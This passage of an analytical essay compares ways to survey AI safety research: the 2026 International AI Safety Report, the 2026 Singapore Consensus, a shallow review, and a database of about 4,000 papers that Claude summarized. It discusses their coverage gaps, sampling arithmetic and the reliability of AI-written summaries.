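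The writers had full discretion over the text and could reject reviewers' comments. They make no policy recommendations, which gives governments less to argue about. They often present both positions where experts disagree. On employment, for example, they write that some economists expect new jobs to offset the losses, while others think widespread automation could significantly reduce employment and wages. They also present four OECD scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration.

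Bengio's report doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, including Bengio. In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he said that the use of AI to build monopolies or hold on to political power gets too little attention, but the report has no separate section on this.

The main benefit for a safety researcher is that Bengio and colleagues have weighed the evidence. They distinguish harms for which there is solid evidence, such as those from AI-generated media, from risks known mostly through laboratory studies, modelling and theory. An interpretability researcher would probably learn little about interpretability from the report but could catch up on biological risks in an afternoon. The 2026 edition is less useful than the 2025 one to readers who define AI safety broadly, because it leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects.

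The report covers evidence published before December 2025, so it was at least two months out of date when it appeared. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) explained that the team decided one report a year was not enough because the first edition had aged so quickly. The team added shorter updates on 15 October and 25 November 2025, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

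The Singapore Consensus deals more directly with what researchers should work on. Its first edition came from a conference in April 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), the second edition, appeared in July 2026. Casper, Mindermann and Oskar Galeev were the lead writers, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. Contributors include people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, all taking part as individuals.

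The writers started from the previous edition, the International AI Safety Report and other recent lists of priorities. They sent a draft to a 14-member steering committee and everyone attending a two-day meeting in May, then revised it over several rounds of written and spoken feedback. Because they were looking for broad consensus, the document is good evidence that American and Chinese researchers can agree that a topic is important, but a reader can't tell which proposals were dropped because somebody objected.

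A list that everyone can accept also tends to be long. Casper and Mindermann sort the priorities into seven policy areas, from cyberattacks to loss of control over AI systems, but don't rank the areas. Someone choosing a first project would still need a mentor to narrow the list.

The list needed several changes after one year. Misuse and malfunctions had become common enough that the revised version has a separate section on society's ability to withstand them, alongside those on risk assessment, development and control. It puts more emphasis on models that can tell when they are being tested, and on openly released models, which are an estimated three to 12 months behind the best closed ones. It also has a new companion report on managing the risks of AI agents.

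In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that it was uncertain whether attackers or defenders would benefit more from AI in cybersecurity. By July, Casper and Mindermann reported that new models had increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. This doesn't settle who benefits more, since defenders can use the same models to find and fix them, but a researcher who had read only the February report would have badly underestimated the pace of change.

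Agreement between the reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Singapore report used the international report as a source and at least ten people, including Bengio, Casper and Mindermann, had named roles in both. Small mistakes can also survive heavy review. The Singapore report gives the date of a paper by Bucknall and colleagues on shared interests in AI safety as 2005 in three places, though the correct year is presumably 2025.

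### The database that Claude read

In spring 2026, the maker of the database of close to 4,000 papers had Claude read them, trying to cover the literature with almost no human reading. The maker had been looking for datasets and techniques to use in experiments, and many were in obscure papers that ordinary searches missed.

Claude found the starting papers, about 350 of them, by searching for AI safety papers and existing lists of them. About 8,000 papers cited at least three of these, and Claude read the roughly 3,000 that it was confident were about AI safety. It recorded each paper's year and authors, summarized it, and added tags to make it easier to find.

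The starting papers and the 3,000 add up to about 3,350, several hundred fewer than the final total, and the maker doesn't explain the difference. Some of it may come from readers, since anyone can submit a missing paper. Claude Opus 4.6 did about 30% of the work and the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 did the rest, so the standard may also have changed partway through.

The starting papers have a large effect on what gets in. Suppose a new paper cites 20 safety papers, and each has the same independent chance p of being among the original 350. The chance that at least three of them are is

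P = 1 − (1 − p)²⁰ − 20p(1 − p)¹⁹ − 190p²(1 − p)¹⁸

The three subtracted terms are the chances of citing none, exactly one and exactly two of the starting papers.

| Chance that a cited safety paper is in the starting set | Chance that the new paper qualifies |
|---|---|
| 30% | 96% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 3% | 2% |

Papers on a topic that is ten times less common in the starting set could therefore be nearly 50 times less likely to be included. These percentages are made up, and real citations come in clusters, but the rule exaggerates any imbalance in the starting set. It also works badly for older papers, which could cite only the starting papers that already existed, and this may partly explain the gaps in 2020 and 2021. Blog posts and other work outside arXiv are underrepresented too.

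The rule would also miss researchers who work on a safety problem under another name. A paper on "entanglement" that cites none of the safety community's work on superposition would never reach Claude. Repeating the search starting from all 4,000 papers would find some of the missing work, but also many more irrelevant papers to sort.

The maker judged most of the papers insubstantial and complained that academics often treat results from models more than a year old as if they described current models. Claude had also scored the papers for novelty, applicability and computing needs, but the maker advised against relying much on those scores, so they add little support for the low opinion of the literature.

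The database is still useful for the job it was built for. The maker used it to find datasets for another project, on testing and reducing political bias in the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. An AI system can also go through all the summaries and suggest which papers to read for a particular problem. If the summaries averaged 100 words, a person reading 250 words a minute could also get through all 4,000 in about 27 hours, while reading the papers at half an hour each would take 2,000 hours.

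### Finding a paper and judging it

These projects used language models for several jobs, with uneven results. The shallow-review team found that AI searches missed a lot and that their filter had "systematic omissions". Going through the surviving links by hand helped correct the sorting but could not recover papers the filter had already removed. The team had set the filter to keep doubtful cases, which should have limited these losses, but they did not report how many relevant papers it removed.

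Comparing papers went worse. The team asked a language model to update their list of agendas to fit the new papers and also tried automatic clustering, but weren't happy with either result. They drew up the categories themselves and kept changing them as they wrote. An agenda depends partly on who works together and what they hope to achieve, which a model may not be able to tell from the papers.

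ETO's classifier, which is not a language model, found about 80% of the safety papers in its test. If a tool has an independent 80% chance of finding each of five papers someone needs, it has about a 33% chance of finding all five. Missing a fifth of the papers hardly matters to a researcher who wants one good dataset, but it could matter a great deal to someone who wants to know whether anybody has already refuted a method.

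Language models also seem to identify a paper's subject better than they judge its importance. Silva's two models agreed more often on whether a paper was about safety or ethics at all than on whether safety was central to it, and the LessWrong survey had trouble getting models to judge whether a paper bears on severe risks.

None of these studies tested whether a paper's conclusions were true. To judge that, a reader has to look at the method, think of other explanations for the result and sometimes rerun the code. A summary based only on the paper will usually repeat the paper's claims, and few alignment papers cite an outside check that could contradict them.

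Even a perfect search tool would save only 22% of the time needed to read up on whether a company's model is hiding a goal. It would remove the 115 hours spent on abstracts but not the 414 spent reading the relevant papers.

Reading AI summaries instead of the papers would save far more time. About 138 papers were relevant to the question, and spending five minutes on a summary of each would take less than 12 hours. But if 5% of the summaries misstated the main result, about seven would be wrong, and the reader wouldn't know which. Checking 30 random summaries against their papers would help somewhat, but even if all 30 were right, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run up to 11.4%.

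People may also check less once they get used to a tool. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too readily. A researcher who has used 50 accurate summaries might well stop opening the papers. The safest compromise is probably to use summaries to choose what to read, and to read in full any paper that a decision depends on.

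### How the substitutes compare

| | Coverage | Delay | Labour | Typical error | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 shallow review | About 800 links on technical safety, from one year | Up to a year | About 140 hours for the entries, plus collecting and review | Missing work and wrong details | Ten reviewers of the draft, 50 specialists asked for a quick look, then readers |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI | At least two months at publication, then up to a year between editions | More than 30 writers, with over 100 experts involved | Evidence that has gone out of date | Government nominees, senior researchers, companies and civil society |
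| 2026 Singapore Consensus | Technical research priorities for general-purpose AI | About two months from meeting to publication, then a year between editions | More than 100 contributors and a two-day meeting | Disagreements that readers can't see | Steering committee and participants |
| Claude-read database | Close to 4,000 papers since 2020, mostly from arXiv | Depends on when the maker updates it | One person for up to a month, plus the cost of running Claude | Missing topics and unchecked summaries | Mostly its users |

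The sources that include more papers get less checking. The expert reports, which include few of the field's papers, are checked the most, followed by the shallow review and then the database. The shallow review may be the most likely to end because it depends on a small team, as the earlier reviews depended on Larks and Shah. New surveys by others may also appear more slowly, since arXiv now requires those in computer science to pass peer review first.

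One useful check on the database would cost very little. The LessWrong survey lists 1,320 safety papers from the three big conferences between 2020 and 2025, and anyone could look up how many of them the database includes. Ecologists use a similar comparison to estimate how many animals live in an area. If two lists have n₁ and n₂ papers, and m papers appear on both, the total number of papers is roughly

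N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

For example, if the database had 3,500 papers from those years and the survey included 700 of them, the estimated total would be 3,500 × 1,320 / 700, or 6,600. The database would contain 53% of the relevant papers.

The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a paper more likely to be on the other. But both lists probably favour well-known topics and miss much of the work on control, which would make the true total higher than the estimate. The two projects also used different definitions of AI safety, so someone would have to read a sample of the papers on only one list to see whether they belong.
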